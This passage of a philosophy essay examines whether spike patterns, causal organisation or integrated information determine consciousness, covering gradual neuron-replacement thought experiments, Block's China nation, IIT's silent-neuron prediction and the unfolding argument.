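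*Consciousness Isn't Substrate-Neutral*, a post on the website Qualia Computing, answers a related worry that if experience depended on a particular material, an engineer might be able to build a system in which the experience had no effects. It compares such a material to a hardware accelerator, a component that speeds up certain calculations. An accelerator contributes to the calculations of a machine that uses one, even if another machine can reach the same results without it.

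Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel give a more general argument similar to the reply about reports. According to the summary in *No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2020), if people's reports are valid, a theory of consciousness whose predictions can vary independently of those reports is false before anyone tests it. A theory on which forced spikes produce no experience fails this condition because it predicts a difference in experience that no report reveals. But someone who holds that theory has a reason to think that forced reports aren't valid, so the argument assumes the point in dispute.

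### Motor neurons and loudspeakers

If spikes are sufficient for an experience because they determine what the person reports, most of the brain's spikes are unnecessary. The motor neurons that control the tongue, lips, larynx and chest determine what a person says. All earlier activity, including firing in the cortex, affects speech only through them. By the same reasoning, spikes in these motor neurons should be sufficient for manifest consciousness, and a surgeon would be able to give a deeply anaesthetised patient a toothache by making them fire in the pattern for "my tooth hurts".

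Muniz avoids this result by defining his pattern to include the earlier spikes in the cortex as well. But once the motor neurons have fired, those earlier spikes make no further difference to the words. If he still includes them, he needs a reason to exclude the voltages and chemicals that also helped produce the report.

The same reasoning can also extend beyond neurons. Muscle contractions determine the sound of speech, whatever caused them, and the sound determines what a listener hears. The listener would therefore hear the same words from a loudspeaker playing a recording as from a patient. Muniz excludes muscles from the argument by assuming that the body doesn't change, but this doesn't explain why experience should depend on spikes rather than on some later step.

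He could answer that one sentence isn't enough. Unlike an anaesthetised patient with electrodes in the motor neurons, a person with a toothache can also say which tooth it is and how long it has hurt. That is a good reason to deny that the patient is in pain, but it depends on what the patient would have said if asked, which a list of spikes doesn't include.

### From sufficiency to identity, and to silicon

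Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that a pattern of spikes is sufficient for experience, not that the two are identical. Muniz claims no more than that, and he leaves aside why a pattern should feel like anything. Both premises would be true if experience were a pattern of spikes, because spikes in the cortex do help cause reports. They would also be true if those spikes produced a separate experience, which then influenced later spikes.

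Researchers who look for neural correlates have a further reason to claim only that neuronal firing is sufficient for an experience. *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* recounts Chalmers's objection to requiring that the firing also be necessary. If it were, a patient whose damaged neurons were replaced by a silicon implant would lose the experience by definition, however well the implant worked. The narrow reading of the identity claim has the same consequence.

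To allow for such implants, Muniz argues that any unit can replace a neuron if, given the same inputs, it has the same effects on the cells that the neuron sends signals to. The spikes elsewhere then stay the same, so behaviour and any manifest experience do too. An engineer could replace the whole brain by repeating this step.

"The same inputs" can be read in two ways. If it covers only the inputs that arrive during the window, a device that plays back a fixed list of spikes will pass, because it never receives any other inputs. If it covers every input the neuron might have received, the new unit has to respond to each of them as the neuron would have. A working implant has to meet this stricter condition, and replacing neurons one by one seems harmless largely because we imagine that each replacement meets it. But such an implant preserves the brain's causal organisation as well as its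 pattern of spikes, so if the patient's experiences survived the operation, we couldn't tell whether the pattern alone would have been enough.

Some people doubt that any artificial unit could meet the stricter condition. *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that neurons also affect one another through the electric fields around them, which artificial neural networks leave out. Muniz can treat these fields as one more influence that acts through spikes. But the objection still matters for his replacement, because if removing a neuron's field changes when its neighbours fire, it also changes the pattern of spikes.

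### A similar premise and the opposite conclusion

In *The case for neurons*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2024) also start from the idea that consciousness affects what happens. They conclude that AI systems running on today's computer chips can't be conscious.

Their central term is dynamical relevance. Take a theory that leaves consciousness out, such as a theory from neuroscience or physics, and call it a reference theory. Consciousness is dynamically relevant if conscious systems change over time in a different way from the one that the reference theory predicts. For a system *S*, a theory of consciousness *M* and a reference theory $T_R$, Kleiner and Ludwig write

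$$S \text{ is conscious in } k_M \;\Rightarrow\; k_M|_{T_R} \neq k_{T_R}$$

Here $k_{T_R}$ is the course of events the reference theory predicts, and $k_M|_{T_R}$ is the course *M* predicts, described in the reference theory's terms. Consciousness is dynamically relevant without qualification if the true theory of consciousness, whatever it is, stands in this relation to at least one reference theory. They illustrate the idea with a car. A heavy box in the boot changes how the car moves, so the load is relevant to a theory that had ignored it, but the colour of the seats is irrelevant because it doesn't affect the car's motion.

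Chip makers try to exclude any such effect. Before production, engineers run simulations to check that nothing in the physics of the chip, such as electrons leaking through a transistor's insulating layer, will disturb the computation. Afterwards they test the finished product. Some faults get through, but Kleiner and Ludwig expect these to be mostly random, whereas the effects of consciousness should be systematic. Their proof then goes as follows:

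1. Suppose that consciousness is dynamically relevant to fundamental physics, and that an AI system on a chip is conscious.
2. The physical events in the chip then differ from those that physics alone predicts.
3. Because of the engineers' checks, both courses of events amount to the same computation.
4. Whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation. So the system would also be conscious if events went as physics alone predicts.
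5. By the definition of dynamical relevance, no conscious system behaves as physics alone predicts. This contradicts step 4, so the AI system isn't conscious.

A lemma covers the remaining cases. If consciousness is relevant to a higher-level theory, such as a theory of neurons, it is also relevant to the fundamental theory beneath it.

Dynamical relevance is the weakest premise, and Kleiner and Ludwig say they haven't established it. Their case for it resembles the defence of Muniz's first premise. If people press a button when they see a flash, the presses are evidence about consciousness only if they depend on whether people consciously saw the flash. In their 2023 preprint, *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, Kleiner and Ludwig wrote that without dynamical relevance the science of consciousness "does not make sense", but in the 2024 article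 they wrote only that it "might not" make sense.

The button presses can depend on experience even if experience is not dynamically relevant in this technical sense. If seeing the flash is a pattern of spikes, as the identity theory holds, the press depends on the seeing because it depends on the spikes. Physics already covers everything that happens in those neurons, so its predictions need no correction to account for the experience.

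Kleiner and Ludwig's theorem applies only if something in a conscious brain departs from what fundamental physics, in practice quantum theory, predicts, because their lemma requires every reference theory to agree with fundamental physics. The car example doesn't meet that requirement. A box in the boot makes the car depart from a theory that ignores boxes, but not from fundamental physics, which covers the box as well. Nobody has observed a brain departing from fundamental physics. Kleiner and Ludwig acknowledge that the mathematics of integrated information theory doesn't include such a departure either, and suggest revising the mathematics.

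Step 4 is also open to doubt. Someone might think that consciousness depends on a chip's electrical activity and slightly disturbs the electrons without changing any result. Kleiner and Ludwig exclude this by defining an AI system's consciousness as a matter of its computation. They also limit the theorem to processors that engineers have checked against a computational specification. The theorem might not cover a circuit whose voltages vary freely, as a neuron's do.

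If consciousness were dynamically relevant, both of Muniz's premises could be true and his inference to silicon could still fail. Experience would change how neurons fire and affect behaviour through their spikes. Engineers might measure how each neuron responds, including any influence of experience, and program a chip to respond the same way. The chip would meet Muniz's condition for preserving the experience. According to Kleiner and Ludwig, it would have no experience, so feeling a toothache couldn't be why it reported one.

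## The view that causal organisation matters and the material does not

Functionalists about consciousness think that experience depends on causal organisation, so they require Muniz's replacement neurons to meet the stricter of the two conditions. They think the material matters only because some materials can't respond in the right way.

### What a copy has to preserve

Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, illustrates the idea with a machine that has two internal states and sells Coke for a dime. In the first state, a dime buys a Coke, while a nickel buys nothing but moves the machine into the second state. In the second, a nickel buys a Coke, a dime buys a Coke with a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. These four rules don't specify what the states are made of, so the machine could be built from gears or relays. A simple version of functionalism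 identifies each mental state with a state in a far larger table of such rules.

The rules hold even when nobody is buying anything. Block points out that a system's organisation at a given moment therefore includes what it would have done with a different input or in a different state.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, applies this to neurons. To specify an organisation, we list the components, the possible states of each, and how each one's next state depends on the present states of all of them and on inputs from outside. For component *i*, this can be written

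$$x_i(t+1) = f_i\big(x_1(t), \dots, x_n(t), I(t)\big)$$

where *x* is a component's state and *I* the outside input. A copy needs the same functions *f*. A spike pattern records only what some of the components did on one occasion. A neuron with just 20 incoming connections, each active or silent at a given moment, could face 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, combinations of input. In 50 milliseconds, at one combination per millisecond, it meets at most 50 of them.

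Two neurons are enough to show the difference. In one circuit, neuron A has a synapse onto neuron B strong enough to make B fire 5 milliseconds after A. In the other, the neurons are not connected, and an outside source stimulates A at 3 milliseconds and B at 8.

| | A drives B | A and B unconnected |
|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | (A, 3), (B, 8) | (A, 3), (B, 8) |
| If something had blocked A's spike | no spikes | (B, 8) |
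| If A had fired again at 20 ms | (A, 3), (B, 8), (A, 20), (B, 25) | (A, 3), (B, 8), (A, 20) |

Two brains could produce the same spikes but differ in their causal organisation. According to the sufficiency claim, they would have the same experience, but a functionalist has no reason to agree. A functionalist also rejects the identity claim because the right organisation could occur in components that exchange numbers and never produce a spike.

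Chalmers defends the principle of organisational invariance, according to which any system with the same organisation as a conscious system, at a fine enough level of detail and in the corresponding state, has the same experiences. The level must be fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. He expects the level of neurons to be fine enough, though a coarser level might do. He proposes the principle as a law of nature, not as a claim that experience *is* organisation, so a dualist could accept it.

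### Replacing neurons one at a time

John Searle argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that no program could produce a mind by itself, and that a thinking machine would need causal powers equal to those of a brain. Pylyshyn (1980) replied with a thought experiment in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*. Suppose chips gradually replace your brain cells, and each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the cell did. You would go on talking as you do now, but Pylyshyn said that on Searle's view you would at some point stop meaning anything by your words. Pylyshyn found this astonishing and thought Searle had given no argument for it. Searle had also compared the mind to milk, which only the right biochemistry can produce. Pylyshyn answered that milk is a substance defined by its chemistry, whereas meaning is not something the brain secretes.

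Pylyshyn was writing about meaning, and he didn't ask what the person would be like halfway through. Chalmers did, and asked it about experience. His "fading qualia" argument (qualia are the felt qualities of experience) starts from the assumption he wants to refute:

1. Robot, a silicon system with the same organisation as a conscious person, experiences nothing.
2. A series of systems leads from the person to Robot, each with one more neuron replaced by a chip. Small converters link the chips to the remaining neurons. The organisation stays the same throughout, which rules out any change in behaviour.
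3. Somewhere along the series, experience either disappears in a single step or fades. Since Robot has none, it can't simply continue.
4. It doesn't disappear in a single step. If it did, swapping one neuron, or even a few molecules inside one, would switch a whole field of experience on and off. Chalmers knows of no law of nature with such a jump in it.
5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has faint experiences. At a basketball game Joe sees tepid pink where the original person saw bright red, yet he says and believes that he sees bright red.
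6. A conscious, rational being whose mind is working properly can't be so thoroughly wrong about its own experience. This rules out Joe, because he reasons exactly as well as the original person.

Chalmers concludes that Robot is conscious. The argument resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain at a time seems to prove that a single grain of sand is a heap. Unlike the puzzle, it allows for borderline cases (premise 3) and gives a separate reason for rejecting them (premise 6). Chalmers claims only to have made the alternatives look unattractive, not to have proved his conclusion.

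Searle had described the middle of the series differently. As the chips go in, you try to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Joe would then know what was happening to him but be unable to tell anyone. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could hold this new belief, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did, and Searle wouldn't want to say that the chips hold it.

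Other critics attack premise 4. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, discusses a proposal by Sebastián and Martínez, who imagine that the vividness of experience, *H*, changes over time according to

$$\dot{H} = LH + H^3 - H^5$$

where *L* reflects the number of active neurons. Vividness can hold steady above zero only if *L* is at least −1/4. At that limit *H* is about 0.71, and any further drop in *L* sends it towards zero. One neuron could therefore make all the difference. But as Mogensen objects, Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that vividness obeys this equation. Even if it did, *H* would pass through every value between 0.71 and zero on the way down, and for that time the person would have faded experience after all.

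### Whether Joe could be wrong

Some people are badly wrong about their experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers sets such cases aside because these patients, unlike Joe, can no longer form beliefs sensibly. Mogensen reports Block's 2023 reply that something is wrong with Joe too, because the processes he uses to examine his experience are malfunctioning. Chalmers can say that Joe is healthy only if health depends on organisation alone, which a critic of functionalism won't accept.

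The everyday evidence for premise 6 is also weaker than it looks. When people become drowsy, their experience fades and their reactions slow down, and they can usually tell. Chalmers cites such cases to show how unusual Joe would be. But in these cases people's organisation changes along with their experience, and nobody has ever checked whether they stay accurate when only their experience changes. Anyone who accepts premise 1 already disbelieves Robot when it claims to be conscious, so they need a reason to trust the same claim from Joe.

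Mogensen offers an alternative in which Joe does not mistake a faint experience for a vivid one. Suppose that an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain. The word "brain" is vague, and once chips have replaced enough neurons, there may be no fact about whether the thing in Joe's head is still a brain. Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle bit by bit with gold. At some stage it is unclear whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anyone else. Likewise, it may be unclear whether Joe still has the original vivid experience, but he definitely doesn't have a pink one.

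Some philosophers think that every vague word has a sharp boundary that we can't locate. On their view, experience would still have to stop at a particular neuron. Mogensen imagines someone writing a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left to read. A vivid experience might likewise end without dimming first.

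This reply depends on how the brain works. If surgeons replaced all the visual neurons first, the rest of the brain might still support hearing and smell, and Joe would then be blind without knowing it. To rule this out, Mogensen has to say that no part of the pattern produces any experience except as part of the whole, which he admits is controversial. He also has to accept that there might be no fact about whether a person feels anything at all. A person who already identifies experience with brain activity can resist Chalmers's argument by accepting both claims, but the reply gives nobody else a reason to make that identification.

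### Switching between red and blue

A critic could accept that a silicon duplicate has experiences but hold that they differ from ours, so that it sees blue where we see red. The fading argument doesn't rule this out. If red turned gradually into blue along the series, the people in the middle would still have vivid experiences with all the usual distinctions, and nobody would be badly mistaken about their own experiences.

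In a second argument, "dancing qualia", Chalmers supposes that a woman sees red where her silicon duplicate sees blue. He divides the replacement of her parts with silicon into ten equal stages. Ten unnoticeable differences can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences, although they differ in only a tenth of their parts. Chalmers keeps the fraction small to rule out the objection that replacing the parts creates a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare.

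Suppose the woman is one of these two neighbours. Surgeons build a silicon version of that tenth of her brain, install it beside her own circuit, and add a switch that connects one or the other to the rest of her brain. While the silicon circuit is disconnected, it does nothing and she still sees red. When it is connected, she has the same working parts as her neighbour, so she has her neighbour's experience, which Chalmers takes for simplicity to be blue. Flipping the switch back and forth therefore alternates her experience between red and blue. But both circuits send identical signals to the rest of her brain, so she never shows surprise or thinks that anything has changed. Chalmers finds it incredible that an attentive, rational person could miss such a change, and concludes that her experience doesn't change.

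To notice a change, however, she must compare what she sees now with what she saw a moment ago. If remembering a colour uses the circuit that the surgeons have replaced, the remembered apple will turn blue along with the one on her desk, and the two will match. She may therefore find no difference even though her experience has changed. A defender of Chalmers's argument can reply that the switch is instantaneous and happens while she is staring at the apple, so she shouldn't need to recall anything. But something in her brain would still have to register a difference, and both circuits send the same signals to the rest of her brain. Her failure to notice follows from how Chalmers set up the case. It is absurd only if people can detect changes in experience that make no difference to the signals in their brains, and nobody has evidence that they can.

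Chalmers has another reason for resisting this conclusion. The molecules in our neurons change all the time while the neurons keep working as before. If experience could change without our noticing, our own colour experiences might be changing now. Someone who thinks living cells are what matters can answer that a neuron with some new molecules is still alive, unlike a chip. Chalmers also says that performing the experiment would leave him more convinced than ever, because he would report a constant red. But his critics predict the same report, so it couldn't settle the disagreement. In 1995 he considered dancing qualia the more powerful argument, but according to Mogensen he has since come to prefer fading qualia.

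Both arguments assume a chip that does everything a neuron does. Chalmers concedes that such a chip might be impossible, for example if no computation could reproduce what a neuron does. That would not refute his principle, which is only about what would be true of a duplicate if there were one, but we could not use the principle to conclude anything about silicon.

### A supporter of integrated information theory

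Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, uses gradual replacement to argue against integrated information theory. Its originator, Giulio Tononi, and Christof Koch hold that even a perfect simulation of a human brain on an ordinary computer would experience nothing. In Shanahan's thought experiment, tiny robots take over Tononi's neurons one by one without his knowledge and pass their signals to an outside computer, which works out the replies, until the computer does all the processing. The result, Twin Tononi, talks just like the original, insists that he is conscious and argues that computers can't be.

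Then someone shows him a scan of his own head. He can refuse to believe the scan, admit that he isn't conscious, or give up his view about computers. The scan is accurate, so refusing to believe it would be unreasonable. Tononi and Koch call their own consciousness the one thing they are absolutely certain of, and the twin will be just as certain of his. Shanahan therefore expects him to change his mind about computers. The original Tononi would have to call him a zombie, a being that behaves like a person but feels nothing.

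But the twin's change of mind isn't evidence that he is conscious. The biological Tononi has the same organisation, so he would react in the same way to a convincing fake scan, and would give up his theory even if it were true.

In a second version, the procedure is reversible. Someone torments Twin Tononi and then restores the biological brain, which now contains memories of agony. Tononi could say that the memories are false but still horrible to have. So Shanahan offers him 10,000 dollars to go through it again, with the memories erased before his neurons resume work. A sincere believer in the theory should accept, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would. He is probably right, but even a person who is 95 percent sure that the simulation feels nothing would refuse, because 10,000 dollars is not worth a 5 percent risk of torture.

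Shanahan's best point concerns self-knowledge. Integrated information theory measures consciousness by Φ, but Tononi hasn't measured his own Φ, and on Shanahan's account its value plays no part in causing him to say that he is conscious. His twin has a very low Φ and says the same thing for matching reasons. It is hard to see why only one of them should count as knowing that he is conscious. A supporter of the theory could answer that the feedback connections that give Tononi's brain a high Φ do help cause his words, even if a computer does that job in his twin. Functionalists don't need this answer, since the organisation they identify as the basis of experience also produces the report. Shanahan doesn't set out to defend functionalism, and he thinks we should decide how to treat human-level AI after we have met it.

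### A chip that grows up with a child

In *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal*, Benitez, Pennartz and Senn (2024) think neuromorphic hardware weakens the objection that no chip could faithfully replace even a single neuron. Neuromorphic circuits can vary continuously in voltage and adjust their connections as they learn, and researchers are developing flexible versions for use inside living tissue.

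Benitez and colleagues imagine doctors giving an implant to a baby whose cortex is degenerating. The implant receives signals from the child's skin, muscles, eyes and ears, and stimulates the muscles used for movement and speech. It learns as the child learns, and may come to represent the child's feelings in order to predict them. Engineers later combine what many such implants have learned into a complete artificial brain, and put it in a robot body. Benitez and colleagues argue that if every piece can contribute to a patient's conscious experience, there is no reason why the whole shouldn't be conscious.

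Giving an implant to a baby who never had a healthy cortex avoids the need to copy a mature neuron exactly. But it also gives up the main advantage of Chalmers's argument, which keeps the organisation the same at every step, because the baby has no healthy cortex for the implant to match. An implant could also help the child move and speak while only the surviving tissue felt anything. The child's own testimony wouldn't settle whether the implant contributed to feeling, because Benitez and colleagues equip it with a language system comparable to GPT-4, which could produce fluent reports by itself.

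They also propose a computation behind awareness, which is learning to tell sensory activity that comes from outside the brain from activity that the brain generates itself. Their model has four networks:

- an encoder, which interprets activity in the sensory areas
- a generator, which produces such activity from within, as in dreams and imagination
- a discriminator, which judges whether the activity is real or imagined
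- a conductor, which directs the flow of signals, tells the discriminator which answer to learn, and controls when the other networks learn

The encoder, generator and discriminator resemble a generative adversarial network, a type of AI in which one network produces fakes and another learns to detect them. During waking, the encoder learns from sensory input while the generator's connections stay fixed. During dreaming sleep, the generator learns to make its scenes more realistic, using the discriminator's output. Benitez and colleagues suggest that a person is aware of being awake or dreaming when the conductor and the discriminator agree, and aware of a particular content when the generator and the encoder agree.

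They set three requirements for an agent that can sense and act on the world. It must represent an outer and an inner world and be able to act on both representations. It must have a conductor that keeps track of which representation the agent is acting on. It must also have a sense of self, tied to the conductor and influenced by emotion.

None of this explains why labelling activity as "real" should feel like anything, and Benitez and colleagues acknowledge that they are postulating the link. But if they are right, a machine could be conscious without matching a human brain neuron by neuron, because whole networks perform the computation and different cells could carry it out.

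### A nation in place of a brain

Block thinks functionalism attributes minds to too many things. He imagines a billion people in China running an artificial body by radio for an hour. Each person carries out one rule, and satellites display a letter that stands for the current state. For example, when the letter is G and input 17 arrives, one citizen sends output 191 and changes the letter to M. The full table of rules describes the organisation of a human mind, so the nation as a whole has that organisation. If pain is simply a state in the table, the nation can be in pain. Block doubts that the nation feels anything beyond what its individual citizens feel. If he is right, pain is more than a state in the table.

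One functionalist answer is that the nation would be far too slow. Block replies that we might meet intelligent beings so slow that we could only follow their conversations on time-lapse film, and their slowness wouldn't show that they had no minds. Another answer is that a billion people are far too few. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) recounts Paul and Patricia Churchland's claim that the job would take at least 10<sup>30,000,000</sup> people, a number so large that our intuitions about it are worthless. A hundred million on/off inputs do have about that many combinations, so a table with a rule for each combination would be that large. But the objection no longer applies if each person does the work of one neuron. Roughly 86 billion people would then be enough, which is more than the earth holds but still imaginable.

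Functionalists also point out that it seems just as strange for a lump of grey tissue to have experiences. Block agrees, but we know that our brains have experiences, and we don't know that the nation does. Its screams and winces don't show that it does, because we can explain them by the fact that someone designed it to imitate us.

Chalmers tries to supply the missing reason by repeating his argument with people in place of chips. Tiny people replace the neurons one at a time, each responding to signals as the neuron did. If the final crowd experiences nothing, then either experience disappears suddenly at some point or a partly replaced person is completely wrong about what he feels. Chalmers accepts that the crowd is conscious. He would say the same of a system in which a single person did all the work and kept track of every component on paper, although the experiences would belong to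 the whole system and not to that person. Anyone who cannot believe this has a reason to reject one of the premises about silicon, since the same premises lead to both conclusions.

A spike theorist who counts timed events in any material has to accept an even odder conscious nation, in which each of the 86 billion people presses a button at times printed on a card and ignores everyone else. If the timing is right, this nation has the pattern and so, on this view, the experience. A functionalist can accept Block's nation and reject this one, because each card reader would press the button at the same times even if everyone else stopped.

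## Integrated information theory on silent neurons and computer chips

According to integrated information theory (IIT), neither nation is conscious. Its supporters agree with functionalists about the card readers, who don't affect one another at all. But IIT's supporters also deny that Block's nation is conscious, because they think a system has experiences only if its physical parts affect one another strongly enough to make it a single thing. For the same reason, they think an ordinary computer running a perfect simulation of a brain would feel next to nothing, although a chip built differently might be conscious.

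### From experience to causes and effects

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, begin with five properties that they think every experience has, and work out what a physical system would need to account for them. An experience exists for the person who has it, whether or not anyone else observes it. It has structure, as when someone sees a red triangle on the left. It is specific, because it differs from every other experience the person could have had. It is unified, so someone who sees HONEYMOON doesn't have one experience of HONEY and another of MOON. It is definite, with certain contents and a certain pace, and no second experience with fewer contents runs alongside it.

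Tononi and Koch reason that a system exists for itself, and not just for an observer, only if its parts make a difference to one another. A neuron's present state makes some past and future states of the system more likely than others. Combinations of neurons do this too, and all these causes and effects together form the system's cause–effect structure. Φ measures how much cutting the system in two at its weakest point would change that structure. If the cut would change nothing, Φ is zero, and the supposed system is really two separate things. Where several overlapping sets of neurons have some Φ, only the set with the highest Φ counts, and Tononi and Koch call it a complex. According to IIT, an experience is identical to the cause–effect structure of a complex in its present state.

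IIT is therefore an identity theory too, but it identifies experience with something that a list of spikes leaves out. Spikes still matter, because the system's present state includes which neurons are firing. Tononi and Koch think the relevant time scale is probably about 100 milliseconds, so shifting a spike by one millisecond might make no difference. In their example, someone watches a film scene with the actress Jennifer Aniston. Some neurons fire strongly, and their firing makes past states that fit her face more likely. Other neurons, which would have fired for a book, are silent, and their silence makes past states that go with books less likely. On this theory, the silent neurons shape the experience as much as the active ones.

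The rule about overlapping sets excludes Block's nation. When two people talk, they affect each other, so the pair has some Φ. But each brain has far more, so there are two experiences and no third one for the pair. Tononi and Koch apply this reasoning to the population of the United States, and it applies equally to a billion people exchanging radio signals.

### Two silent units

A system of two units shows how the causes can differ while the activity stays the same. Each unit, A or B, is either on or off at each step, and both are currently off. In one arrangement, each unit copies the other's last state. In another, each copies its own. In a third, each is wired to copy the other, but someone has disabled B so that it stays off whatever A does.

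| | Each copies the other | Each copies itself | Each copies the other, but B is disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | both stay off | both stay off | both stay off |
| If A had been on | B comes on at the next step | A stays on, B stays off | B stays off |
| Φ of the pair | above zero | zero | zero |

To see where the Φ comes from, cut the connection from A to B in the first arrangement. IIT's mathematics represents a cut by replacing the signal with random noise. Before the cut, A is off, so B is certain to be off at the next step. After the cut, B has an even chance of being on or off. A simplified measure of the difference that A makes to B is

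$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{B off next, connection intact})}{P(\text{B off next, connection cut})} = \log_2 \frac{1}{0.5} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

B makes the same difference to A. This is the basic calculation, though the full one also includes causes and compares every way of dividing the system. In the second arrangement, Φ is zero because there is no connection to cut. In the third, Φ is zero because A has no effect on B, and a pair's Φ is zero unless each affects the other.

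An empty list of spikes describes all three arrangements. A longer list can also fail to distinguish between arrangements. For example, if both units start on, they stay on and fire at every step in both of the first two arrangements. The identity claim implies that those two pairs have the same experience, if they have any. According to IIT, only the first pair is a single thing that could have an experience.

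Functionalists can also distinguish these arrangements, since the units would respond differently to a change. But IIT also distinguishes between some systems that perform the same function. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes three such systems, each made of three on/off units, that have the same overall dynamics. The units interact differently in each system, and one system splits into two smaller complexes.

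Two units are enough for a case like this. If units A and B copy each other, two of their joint states (both on, both off) stay the same and the other two alternate. A second pair has a unit C that never changes and a unit D that switches between on and off at every step while C is on. It also has two joint states that stay the same and two that alternate, so an engineer who relabelled the states could use either pair for the same task. But D never affects C, so the second pair has no Φ. Chalmers compares systems component by component, so he wouldn't say the two pairs have the same organisation either. He disagrees with IIT about what counts as a component, which becomes important with computers.

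### Silent and disabled neurons

Tononi and Koch compare a silent neuron to the dog in the Sherlock Holmes story, whose failure to bark was a clue because it could have barked. A neuron that a drug has disabled is like a dog that can't bark, so its silence is no longer evidence. IIT therefore predicts that disabling neurons that were going to stay silent anyway will change the experience without changing any spikes, which contradicts both the identity claim and the sufficiency claim. Tononi and Koch also think that an almost silent cortex could support an experience, and suggest that some meditators come close to this when they aim at awareness without content.

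The prediction sounds incredible, but Tononi and Koch point to evidence that a lot of firing isn't enough for consciousness. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose most of it have trouble walking and speaking clearly but don't report any loss of experience. During a generalised epileptic seizure, neurons fire intensely and in step, and consciousness disappears. IIT's explanation is that the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, and that a seizure makes the interactions between cortical regions weak and uniform. A spike theorist can reply that these are the wrong patterns of firing, but would still have to explain which patterns produce consciousness and why.

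IIT's explanation is also less exact than it sounds. Nobody has calculated Φ for a cerebellum or a cortex, because the number of states, subsets and possible cuts grows exponentially with the number of units. A hundred on/off units have about 10<sup>30</sup> joint states. Supporters calculate Φ for networks of three to six units and generalise to larger ones with a similar layout. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) defends this practice as normal in physics and ecology.

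### The experiment on mice

A project called INTREPID is testing the prediction about disabled neurons. It is an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on experiments and on what each theory predicts. According to the University of Amsterdam's *INTREPID*, the project tests IIT against two theories in which the brain constructs experience by predicting its sensory input. One of them, active inference, ties conscious perception to actively sampling the world, for instance by moving the eyes. The other, neurorepresentationalism, holds that conscious perception requires neural activity but not movement.

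Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025) describes an experiment in which mice perform a spatial vision task while researchers switch off chosen groups of neurons using optogenetics, which makes genetically modified neurons respond to light. IIT's supporters predict that inactive neurons contribute to what the mouse sees, and their opponents predict that only active ones do. Umberto Olcese and Kengo Takahashi run the experiment in Amsterdam, and Rafael Yuste's laboratory at Columbia University is to repeat it. The theorists may not change their predictions once the experiment has started.

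The foundation, which is paying for the project, expected it to run for several years. In August 2025, Corcoran, Haun and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness*, still wrote of its hypotheses as ones that "will be tested", and Albantakis described the silent-neuron prediction that year as under evaluation. (A different collaboration, reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace* (2025), compared IIT with another theory using other predictions.)

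Even a clear result may be hard to interpret, because a mouse shows what it sees by moving, and different movements require different spikes. Muniz's proposed test has the same problem. If the disabled neurons would have stayed silent for the whole trial, disabling them doesn't change any other neuron's firing, so the mouse has to behave as before, whatever happens to its experience. If its behaviour does change, some neuron must have fired differently, perhaps because the disabled cells would have fired later in the trial or because the light affected their neighbours.

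A change in the mouse's choices would therefore count against a spike theory that considers only the firing while the mouse looks at the image, but not against one that also includes the firing up to the response. If the choices stay the same, a public prediction by IIT's supporters will have failed, but they could still say that the mouse's experience changed without affecting what it did. In its own account, the foundation concedes that the experiments may not prove or disprove any of the theories.

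Another INTREPID experiment uses human volunteers, who can describe what they see. Every eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina, and the researchers are studying how people perceive the space around it. IIT predicts that altered connections between neurons will change how that space looks. But any difference the volunteers report must again come with a difference in spikes.

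### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Doerig and colleagues turned the dependence on reports into a general objection, which they called the unfolding argument. It relies on the fact that a larger network without feedback can replace a network with feedback.

Suppose a unit switches on when a sensor detects a flash, then stays on because it feeds its output back to itself. Over ten steps, a chain of ten units can do the same job. The first reads the sensor at step one and passes the result to the second, which combines it with the reading at step two, and so on down the chain. The last unit gives the same answer as the original, but no signal returns to the unit that sent it. Tononi and Koch accept that any network with feedback has a feed-forward equivalent that gives approximately the same outputs over a limited number of steps, and that this equivalent has zero Φ. A feed-forward copy of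 a human brain could talk just like a person, and they call it a perfect zombie.

The objection is that such a copy would pass every test that the person passed. It would press "seen" or report a dream whenever the person did. Scientists can connect a brain's structure with experience only through such reports. If they trust the copy's reports, IIT is false, because the copy has no Φ. If they don't, Doerig and colleagues argue, no experiment can show that the feedback mattered. Kleiner and Hoel's argument about reports, which challenged the idea that forced spikes produce no experience, generalises this one.

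IIT's supporters reply that reports aren't the only evidence. Albantakis points out that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, but that no such check exists for the copy. IIT should explain what changes in us when we fall asleep or see something new before anyone applies it to strange machines. Tononi and Koch compare this to how physicists inferred black holes from a theory that had succeeded elsewhere, before astronomers confirmed that they exist.

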